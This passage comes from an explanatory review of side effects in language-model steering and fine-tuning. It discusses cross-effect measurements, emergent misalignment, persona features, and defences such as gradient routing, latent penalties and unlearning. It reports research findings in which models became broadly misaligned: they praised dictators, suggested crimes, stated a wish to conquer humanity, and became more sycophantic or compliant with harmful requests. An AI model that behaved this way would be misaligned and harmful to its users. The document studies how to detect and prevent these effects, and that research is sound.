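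A side effect can only appear on prompts where the affected behaviour could occur, so the team used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, the team found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text, and tested five evenly spaced strengths across that range. The model wrote four answers to each prompt at each strength. A separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

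The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j takes three steps:

1. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the 20 scores for behaviour j against the steering strength.
2. Average the slopes over the 96 prompts to get Mᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply by the width of the range of strengths, wᵢ, to get the total change in score: Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ.

Suppose the strength of a thoroughness vector varies from −0.04 to 0.04, and the average score for giving examples rises linearly from 2.0 to 2.4. The slope is 0.4/0.08 = 5 points per unit of strength, and the total change is 0.4 points. Steering from zero to the maximum strength would produce only half of this change, or 0.2 points.

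The team divided each average slope by its standard error to separate real effects from noise. If the 96 slopes in the example have a standard deviation of 15, this gives t = 5/(15/√96) ≈ 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.0015. The smaller Gemma model required 3,432 such tests, so a cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 172 false positives even if steering had no side effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/3,432, and treats the k smallest as significant. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries to roughly 5% or less. Here k was 1,124, so the cut-off was about 0.016 and the example would pass.

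### How common side effects are

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The typical side effect was modest, but some were large. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. The number of side effects ranged from 9 for detecting harmful intent to 36 for initiative. The experiment could not detect changes smaller than about 0.10 to 0.12 points, so some pairs with no detected effect may have smaller ones.

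Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so general disturbance of the model doesn't explain these results. That control covered only six cells. The team also rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, and the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86, which is further evidence that the effects are real.

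### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Vectors that increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching also tended to make answers less punchy and less minimal, while other vectors did the reverse. The team describes this as a trade-off between elaboration and terseness.

We can write the pattern as

Mᵢⱼ = eᵢsⱼ + rᵢⱼ,

where eᵢ is how much vector i increases elaboration, sⱼ is how strongly behaviour j responds to elaboration, and rᵢⱼ is the remainder. Two vectors can then have similar side effects because both make answers more elaborate, even if their target behaviours have little else in common.

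The team also used the participation ratio, (Σσₖ²)²/Σσₖ⁴, to estimate how many patterns the matrix contains, where σₖ is the strength of the k-th pattern. The ratio is 1 for a single pattern and 5 for five equally strong ones. After the team rescaled the columns so that no sensitive behaviour dominated, the ratio was 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled matrices. Without the rescaling, it was about 2.3.

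Such a pattern could come from the judge, for example if it gave longer answers higher scores on many behaviours. But on unsteered text, the strongest pattern in the scores explained only 8.6–10.0% of their variance. Answer length alone explained 11–19% of the variance in side effects, and removing the usual effect of length from the scores left the dominant pattern in place. Even so, a vector's position in this pattern correlated at 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it changed answer length. Vectors that lengthen answers therefore also seem to change the content of those answers in similar ways.

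This suggests that much of the entanglement may come from shared features of style rather than separate overlaps between pairs of behaviours. If so, a researcher could estimate many of a new vector's side effects by measuring how it changes elaboration. They might also be able to remove the elaboration component once, instead of projecting out dozens of behaviours separately. The team didn't test either idea, and a pattern in behaviour scores doesn't prove that the model has a single direction for elaboration. The choice of behaviours may also have influenced the pattern, because many of them involve adding something to an answer, such as documentation or next steps.

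Correcting for style would still leave many side effects. The dominant pattern accounted for 67–71% of the total squared size of the significant effects, but 43–50% of individual effects came mostly from outside that pattern. For four core safety behaviours, the pattern's share of the squared size was 41% and 43% on the Gemma models and 60% on Qwen.

### Why cosine similarity fails as a safety check

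A common safety check is to compare a new steering vector with the model's refusal direction and assume that a low cosine similarity means the vector won't affect refusal. This works only if vectors closer to the refusal direction increase refusal more. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports correlations between similarity and change in refusal of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were between 0.06 and 0.19, so the data rule out a moderate positive correlation, though they can't show that it is exactly zero.

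The side effect between two behaviours can depend on which one is steered. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. A stricter test confirmed all 39 such pairs on the smaller Gemma model, 89 of the 90 that could be checked on the larger one, and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

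Cosine similarity can't predict these pairs because it is symmetric:

f(v_A, v_B) = f(v_B, v_A)

Suppose steering A changes B by 0.4 and steering B changes A by −0.2. Any symmetric measure must give the same prediction for both effects, so it cannot match both. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.1, which has the wrong sign for the second effect.

The elaboration pattern could produce such pairs. If a thoroughness vector lengthens answers, the model may have more room to express uncertainty. If an uncertainty vector makes the model hedge briefly and stop, its answers become less thorough. This explanation would fit the example above, but the team didn't test it.

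The team tested how well cosine similarity predicts side effects overall by holding out one behaviour at a time and predicting its row and column from the rest of the matrix. The table shows how much of the variance each measure explained.

| Measure | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Best variant for that model | 22% | 23% | 19% |

The best variant on the Gemma models first rescales the activation space to give less weight to directions that ordinarily vary a lot. On Qwen, the standard cosine did best. A researcher would therefore already need the cross-effect matrix to know which variant best predicts it. The cosine's symmetry only partly explains these low scores, since most pairs with significant effects in both directions had matching signs.

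### Forecasting side effects without steering

The team's own forecasting method treats the steered and affected behaviours differently. It needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for the full matrix. It works as follows:

1. Record each answer's activations at the layer where steering would take place and at a layer four or five layers later.
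2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. Train a probe rⱼ on the later activations to predict the judge's score for each behaviour j.
4. Use the map to carry the steering vector vᵢ forward, then measure its effect on the probe: M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ.

Steering one behaviour can be predicted to raise another's score even when steering the second is predicted to lower the first's. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged. Thoroughness has steering vector (1, 0) and probe (1, −0.2), and uncertainty has steering vector (0, 1) and probe (0.3, 1). Each vector raises its own probe's score by 1, but steering thoroughness also raises the uncertainty score by 0.3, while steering uncertainty lowers the thoroughness score by 0.2. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0, which would suggest no side effects.

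The team tested the method on new steering vectors by using it to rank each vector's effects and comparing this ranking with the measured one. The table gives the average rank correlations, calculated using only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
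| Map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map improves the forecast, but the results are still far below the limit. Copying works better still, but it requires a matrix that someone has already measured. When all 67 behaviours were included, even those the probes detected poorly, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

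The method is more useful for predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. The team flagged the tenth of cells with the largest predicted effects, and the forecast had the right sign for 68%, 78% and 71% of them on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right for 50–58%. But ordinary cosine was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the cells it flagged, and the differences were not statistically significant. The forecast's clearer advantages are that its rankings are better and that it can cover behaviours with no working steering vector.

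The forecast is much less useful for finding the largest side effects. The flagged cells included only 18–23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, although the forecast had the right sign for at least 90% of those effects. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, and listing those behaviours was a more accurate way to find large effects. The forecast also doesn't predict how many points a score will change.

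Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Even when they received the true change in activations from steering the model, the correlations were only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. Probes refitted to measured side effects reached 0.65 to 0.70, so the activations contain much more information about side effects than the original probes extracted.

The scores themselves may also be unreliable. A second language model ranked answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one author rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the author's agreement with the judge reached the team's target for only four behaviours.

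### Side effects on other benchmarks

Side effects also appear in tests that do not rely on this list of behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used five steering methods to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias in three models, then tested the models on 18 data sets. They measured side effects as

Entanglement = √(average squared change on the data sets outside the target area)

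For example, changes of 2, −2 and 10 percentage points give √((4 + 4 + 100)/3) = 6. Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling out.

Steering hardly changed reasoning, with average entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left. A check on general ability could therefore miss the most important side effects.

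Prompting can also change a model's behaviour, so it is a useful baseline for steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. No activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the main prompting method without causing greater side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intervention. The targets were 500 concepts from a list of sparse-autoencoder latents, so the results might differ for behaviours such as flattery. One advantage of steering is that its strength is easy to adjust.

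### When steering fails on its target

A steering vector can also weaken the behaviour it targets. In Braun's tests on 36 data sets, steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between data sets. Changing the prompts used to build the vectors didn't solve the problem, which affected 29–43% of questions for each of the seven prompt types.

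One warning sign is visible before steering. Braun measured how well a vector separates positive from negative training examples with

d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances),

after projecting the activations onto the steering direction. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 2. If the standard deviations are 4, d′ is 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily. Steering was more reliable on data sets with a higher d′.

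An average can hide the same inconsistency in side effects. Each cell of the cross-effect matrix averages over six kinds of prompt, so an effect that is positive on coding prompts and negative on prompts from upset users could average to zero. The team tried to measure these differences on the smaller Gemma model, but the results from one half of the prompts had a correlation of only 0.28 with those from the other half. The matrix therefore gives little reliable information about whether a side effect is worse in one context than in another.

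Changing the language of the prompt can worsen the side effects of steering. When Yang and colleagues switched prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering often still produced the target concept, but the answers tended to become less relevant and less fluent.

Success on one model is also weak evidence that a method will work on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method adds function vectors to the activations, and another replaces an activation with a task vector, which is an activation saved from a prompt containing examples. Results varied widely, and several model families showed no improvement or got worse even after extensive tuning.

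The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, and leaves the activations unchanged. It relies on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers gave little information about which answer was true.

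### Applying a vector only in the relevant context

Conditional steering tries to reduce side effects by leaving the model alone when the target behaviour isn't at issue. It adds a gate g, between 0 and 1, to the usual formula:

h′ = h + g(h)αv

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes conditional activation steering (CAST), which applies a behaviour vector only if the cosine similarity between the activation and a condition vector exceeds a threshold. *GAPS* (2026) instead controls the change to each number in the activation separately. It selects numbers that distinguish the wanted concept from the unwanted one, then changes each only when its current value is more typical of the unwanted concept.

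For the flattering model, the gate could open when a user proposes an answer. Suppose this happens in 20% of conversations, and the vector reduces honest agreement by 10 points wherever it acts. If the gate opens in 90% of these conversations and 5% of the others, the average loss falls from 10 points to

0.2 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 2.2 points.

Among users who propose an answer, the average loss is still 9 points, and it matters most that the model agrees with these users when they are right. Gating limits a vector to one context but doesn't separate two behaviours that occur together in that context.

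Deng and colleagues tested gating with language-specific latents. To make a model continue a text in another language, they added a steering vector only at tokens where the top two latents for the original language were active. They compared gated steering at three layers with ordinary steering at one layer, because ordinary steering became less effective when they applied it to more layers.

| Model and language | Success, ordinary | Success, gated | Loss on other languages, ordinary | Loss on other languages, gated |
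|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Spanish | 82.2% | 96.2% | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 77.0% | 91.2% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Chinese | 84.7% | 71.9% | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Vietnamese | 85.0% | 94.8% | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Thai | 88.7% | 85.6% | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Across three models and nine languages, gating raised the success rate and reduced the loss on other languages in 20 of 27 cases. In five others, it reduced that loss but also lowered the success rate. The gates sometimes opened on other languages. If they had stayed closed, the loss on those languages would have been nearly the same in every test of a given model, but for Llama it ranged from 2.7 to 4.7.

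Siu and colleagues tested CAST on safety behaviours. Their standard method rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but side effects often more than doubled. They also tried replacing the filter with CAST's gate. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, and side effects stayed close to those of the standard method. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added only minor side effects.

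Gating worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, which made the gate open too often. Even where the average results were good, some models had serious side effects. After gated steering against one kind of hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B complied with more harmful requests, showed more explicit bias and did worse on moral judgements.

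A gate that adjusts the steering strength at each token doesn't remove the side effects either. One such method in Yang and colleagues' comparison learns its steering direction and gate together. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised expression of the target concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but its normalised side-effect measures worsened by 0.12 on average.

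## Why does training one behaviour bring out another, and can training keep them apart?

Training a behaviour into a model can also have side effects, which are harder to undo than those of steering because training changes the model's weights. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) call it a behavioural coupling when fine-tuning a model towards one behaviour also brings out another. They cite a study in which training models to give warmer answers made them more sycophantic. A developer could therefore get something like the flattering model without training on flattery.

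### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no hint of the flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

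Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the team presented the insecure code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the security-course text is nearly identical to the original but implies a different intent. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the broad change.

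*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect outside programming. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

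*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds. Nadaf failed to reproduce the result of the security-course control in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on insecure code gave misalignment rates of 1.8–5.2%, while training on the security-course version gave 4.5–8.0%.

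Properties of the training data unrelated to misalignment can also affect the results of training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after training on only a few aligned examples, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Do different fine-tunes change the same direction?

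If training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code have the same broad effect, both may strengthen the same feature. To look for it, Wang and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most and steered the model with each one. Ten of them affected misalignment especially strongly.

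The most effective latent, which the team calls "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

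Some of the shared structure may exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an unmodified model the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional "persona subspace" for each of four domains. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. Misaligned models trained on different domains also had a similar direction in their activations (0.90 similarity, compared with 0.11 in a control).

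With an overlap score of 0.51, much of each subspace is still specific to its domain. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more, at 0.80, so high overlap alone doesn't show that a direction represents misalignment.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared attention heads in three separately fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three heads were important in all of the versions, and activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another. The versions therefore seem to share some of the components that produce misalignment.

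### Why training prefers the general solution

A shared direction makes broad misalignment possible, but a model could instead learn to give bad advice only about medicine. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes Soligo and colleagues' explanation that broad misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. Soligo and colleagues suppressed broad misalignment by penalising drift from the original model, but the misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

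A linear example shows why the general change can be smaller. Suppose we train a model to praise people who ask about medicine. Medical questions have activations h = (2, 1), where the first number is a feature shared by all requests for advice and the second is a feature for medicine. Cooking questions have activations h = (2, 0). If training adds weights w, the amount of praise is w·h. The target for medical questions is 1.

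| Solution | Weights | Length of w | Praise in medicine | Praise in cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training only on medical questions moves the weights along (2, 1), so it reaches the general solution. The shared feature is stronger, so using it requires a smaller change to the weights. The medical data doesn't penalise the praise that then appears in cooking answers. Reaching the narrow solution requires some information about other topics, such as cooking answers without praise.

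Other evidence suggests that ordinary training rarely finds a narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task. No strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts, which is consistent with the model using shared features for both.

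Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning too, by rewarding incorrect answers. The reward is a single number per answer, so it gives the model much less information than an example to copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model may already represent it.

### Creating a coupling with documents

In emergent misalignment, the behaviours are already coupled before fine-tuning begins. Hahm and colleagues instead created couplings themselves, so they knew which behaviours the training text had linked. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours.

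| Character | First behaviour | Second behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics and computing | Wants to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Urges users to give up human friends |

The experiment had two stages:

1. **Formation.** The team trained a model to predict the text of 1,000 documents about one character, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and fiction. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text.
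2. **Behaviour fine-tuning.** They trained the model on 1,000 questions with answers that showed only the first behaviour. For Acaciawl, the model learned to name the owl as its favourite animal, and the data never targeted its preference in trees.

The researchers tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model. For each behaviour, they collected 100 answers and had another language model judge them.

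The second behaviour appeared in 0% of answers after either training stage alone, and in 23–93% after both, depending on the model and character. A model trained to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to state that it wanted to conquer humanity. Two other language models judged the same answers and gave similar results.

The team trained the Qwen model on other, similar behaviours to check whether any further training would have the same effect. The model learned each one perfectly, but the second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49–93% after training on the original first behaviour.

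| Character | Alternative training | Rate of the second behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers cats | 0% |
| Acaciawl | Prefers eagles | 9% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in artificial intelligence | 0% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in chemistry | 10% |
| Ducky | Explains science like Mickey Mouse | 4% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a teacher | 0% |

For Acaciawl, the model may have learned some of this selectivity directly from the documents. The instructions for writing them specified that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. The instructions for the other two characters had no such rule, so the rule can't explain all of the results.

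Couplings can also form a chain. The team added 1,000 documents that linked each second behaviour to a third. In these documents, those who love acacias also love the South Korean city of Gumi, a would-be conqueror wants a Dyson sphere around Polaris, and an assistant that discourages friendships recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After being trained only on the first behaviour, the Qwen model showed the third in 100%, 71% and 64% of answers, respectively. A language model checked the 8,098 documents and found none that described the first and third behaviours together. Someone could therefore read every document about the first behaviour without finding the source of the third.

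Coupling between two behaviours doesn't always work in both directions. Training on the second behaviour brought out the first in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. The team suggests that because the answers discouraging friendships were not in the style of a rubber duck, they may have trained the model away from that style.

### When perpendicular vectors still produce both behaviours

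Training one behaviour may bring out another because their directions overlap, so strengthening one also strengthens the other. Hahm and colleagues tested this by steering models that had been trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on any behaviour. Adding a difference-in-means vector for the first behaviour also brought out the second.

They then built a vector for the second behaviour and projected it out of the first behaviour's vector, which made the two vectors perpendicular at the layer they steered. The second behaviour still appeared about as often as before, though it should have disappeared if the overlap were the only cause.

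| Vector added | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| First behaviour's vector | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Same vector after the projection | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| First behaviour's vector, in a model without the documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both vectors could still produce the first behaviour in 100% of answers. The table shows the highest rates across 32 layers and several steering strengths, which overstate the typical effect. Each setting had ten answers, so a difference of 10 points is a single answer. But steering never produced the second behaviour in the model that had not read the documents, so picking the highest rates from many settings doesn't explain the result.

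This is strong evidence against an account based only on overlap between the two extracted directions. It doesn't rule out a third feature that both behaviours share. Suppose activations have separate coordinates for a persona, for owls and for acacias. The owl vector is (1, 1, 0) and the acacia vector is (1, 0, 1), so both contain the persona. Projecting the acacia vector out of the owl vector gives

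(1, 1, 0) − ½(1, 0, 1) = (½, 1, −½)

The result is perpendicular to the acacia vector but still contains half of the persona. If later layers rely mainly on the persona when the model names a favourite tree, the model will still choose the acacia.

Later layers could also compute the acacia preference from the owl preference, even if the two share nothing at the steered layer. In either case, the coupling would not show up in the angle between the two vectors, which is also a poor guide to the side effects of steering.

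### The persona hypothesis

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah proposed in 2026 that a model learns many personas, or characters, before fine-tuning. Training it on one behaviour may select a persona with that behaviour, which also brings out the persona's other traits. On this hypothesis, training on insecure code brings out a malicious character, and training on praise for owls brings out Acaciawl.

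The hypothesis fits the security-course control, because an instructor can write insecure code without being malicious. Wang and colleagues also found that some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. Vetter and colleagues traced the features that control misalignment to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. However, a feature labelled "toxic persona" could represent something narrower, such as a style of writing.

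The chained couplings are harder to interpret. The documents linking the second and third behaviours never named the original characters, so the text didn't describe one persona with all three behaviours. The model may have merged the characters, or it may have learned two associations and applied them in sequence. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

Nadaf contrasts a version of the persona hypothesis with a simpler account, in which the weight changes for a narrow task happen to affect other behaviours too. He measured how much the first training step favoured misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code had a slightly larger effect than the same code with an educational framing, which supports the idea that the implied intent matters. But harmless chat had an even larger effect, so the measurement doesn't clearly favour either account.

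### Gradient routing

Instead of relying on training to find a narrow solution, developers can choose which part of the network learns from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight. For an activation a, they use

a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The network computes the same output whatever the value of m, but training can change the earlier weights through this activation when m is 1 and not when m is 0. The mask m depends on the example, so flattering answers could update one group of neurons while other answers update the rest. Developers could then delete the neurons updated by flattering answers.

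In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model from scratch. Wherever the next word was "California", they let gradients through only one number in the activations of layers 6–18. Adding to that number later made the model write about California. The same number had also become associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the team had not restricted the gradients for those words. They call this absorption, which is different from feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. Because of this effect, developers may not have to label every example of an unwanted behaviour.

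Routing requires knowing what to label and deciding where to put it before training. Removing neurons afterwards can damage the model, so the team then trains it briefly to repair the damage. The experiments used models of up to 700 million parameters and did not test whether routing prevents emergent misalignment.

### Blocking unwanted directions during fine-tuning

Researchers can remove unwanted directions from an existing model's activations while they fine-tune it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. Nadaf similarly projected the persona subspace out of every activation during training, which reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. However, removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the method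 didn't separate the narrow behaviour from the broad misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closer to separating them. They first let a copy of the model become misaligned, then used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 latents that could both cause and reverse the misalignment. They fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those latents:

L = L_task + λ · mean of Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,base)²

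Here zₖ is the latent's value in the model during training, and zₖ,base is its value in the original model on the same text. The penalty applies only when a latent rises above its original value or, for latents that fall as the model becomes misaligned, only when it drops below that value.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give bad advice in six domains while penalising latents they had found using financial advice. At one penalty strength, emergent misalignment fell by 93% on average. The model gave the intended bad advice only about 4% less often, in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random latents did not reduce misalignment.

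Misalignment returned after several passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new latents at the same layer that could also control the misalignment, which suggests that the model had learned to use directions outside the blocked set. Their method also requires an example of the misaligned model, so developers have to know what they want to prevent.

### Persona vectors, penalties and extra data

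Steering can also help during training. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, difference-in-means vectors for character traits, and used them for preventative steering. To stop a model from learning to be evil, they add the "evil" vector to its activations during fine-tuning and remove the vector afterwards. Since the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change as much to produce it.

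Kaczér and colleagues compared this with several other defences. One is a penalty on changes to the model's predictions:

L = L_task + λ · KL(new model, original model)

One method penalises changes to the model's activations. Inoculation prompting is similar to preventative steering but uses a written instruction, telling the model to be evil during training but not afterwards. Researchers also tried adding ordinary question-and-answer examples equal to 5% of the training data. They either chose these at random or selected ones to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did.

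The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harmful medical advice. An ideal method would reduce the first rate to zero without changing the second.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions | Must developers know the unwanted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | – |
| Penalty on predictions | 1.6% | 35.8% | No |
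| Penalty on activations | 20.2% | 51.3% | No |
| "Evil" persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | Yes |
| Random ordinary examples | 4.4% | 52.0% | No |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | Yes, to train the misaligned models used for selection |

The selected examples came closest to a clean separation. They also worked on insecure code when the misaligned models used for selection had been trained only on medical, legal and security data, so knowing the general kind of misbehaviour was enough to select useful examples. Each result comes from a single run.

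*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, mixing in examples of the model describing itself worked better than inoculation prompting or mixing in ordinary examples.

The penalty on predictions can prevent useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, but with the penalty the model stayed at 0–1%. They computed the penalty on the training examples, so it discouraged the changes the task required. A penalty computed only on other topics would avoid this conflict, but developers would have to choose topics where the unwanted change would show. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

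Persona vectors caused a different problem in a reinforcement-learning test on mathematics. Training normally raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but adding the evil vector at low strength kept accuracy at 66%, and adding it at high strength reduced accuracy to 38%.

Preventative steering can also have side effects on safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while adding a hallucination vector. At the highest steering strength, the models still hallucinated in at least 70% of their answers, but attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 39–85 percentage points less often. Some of this improvement probably came from counteracting the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much less likely to refuse.

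A sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent side effects. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these tests.

### Unlearning the coupled behaviour

If developers already know that training one behaviour brings out another, they can try to remove the second before training the first. Hahm and colleagues did this with negative preference optimization, which makes unwanted answers less probable than they were in the original model. They used 1,000 examples of each second behaviour and only 50 training updates. When they then trained the first behaviour, it still appeared in 98–100% of answers, and the second no longer appeared.

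This shows that developers can break a coupling without losing the behaviour they want. The main difficulty is finding the coupling first, which is why Hahm and colleagues call the result a proof of principle. Prompting might make the search easier. When the researchers told models trained on the documents to show the first behaviour, the second appeared in 45–56% of answers, without further training. But the developer would still have to ask the right question, since testing whether Ducky explains science well would not reveal what it says about the user's friends.
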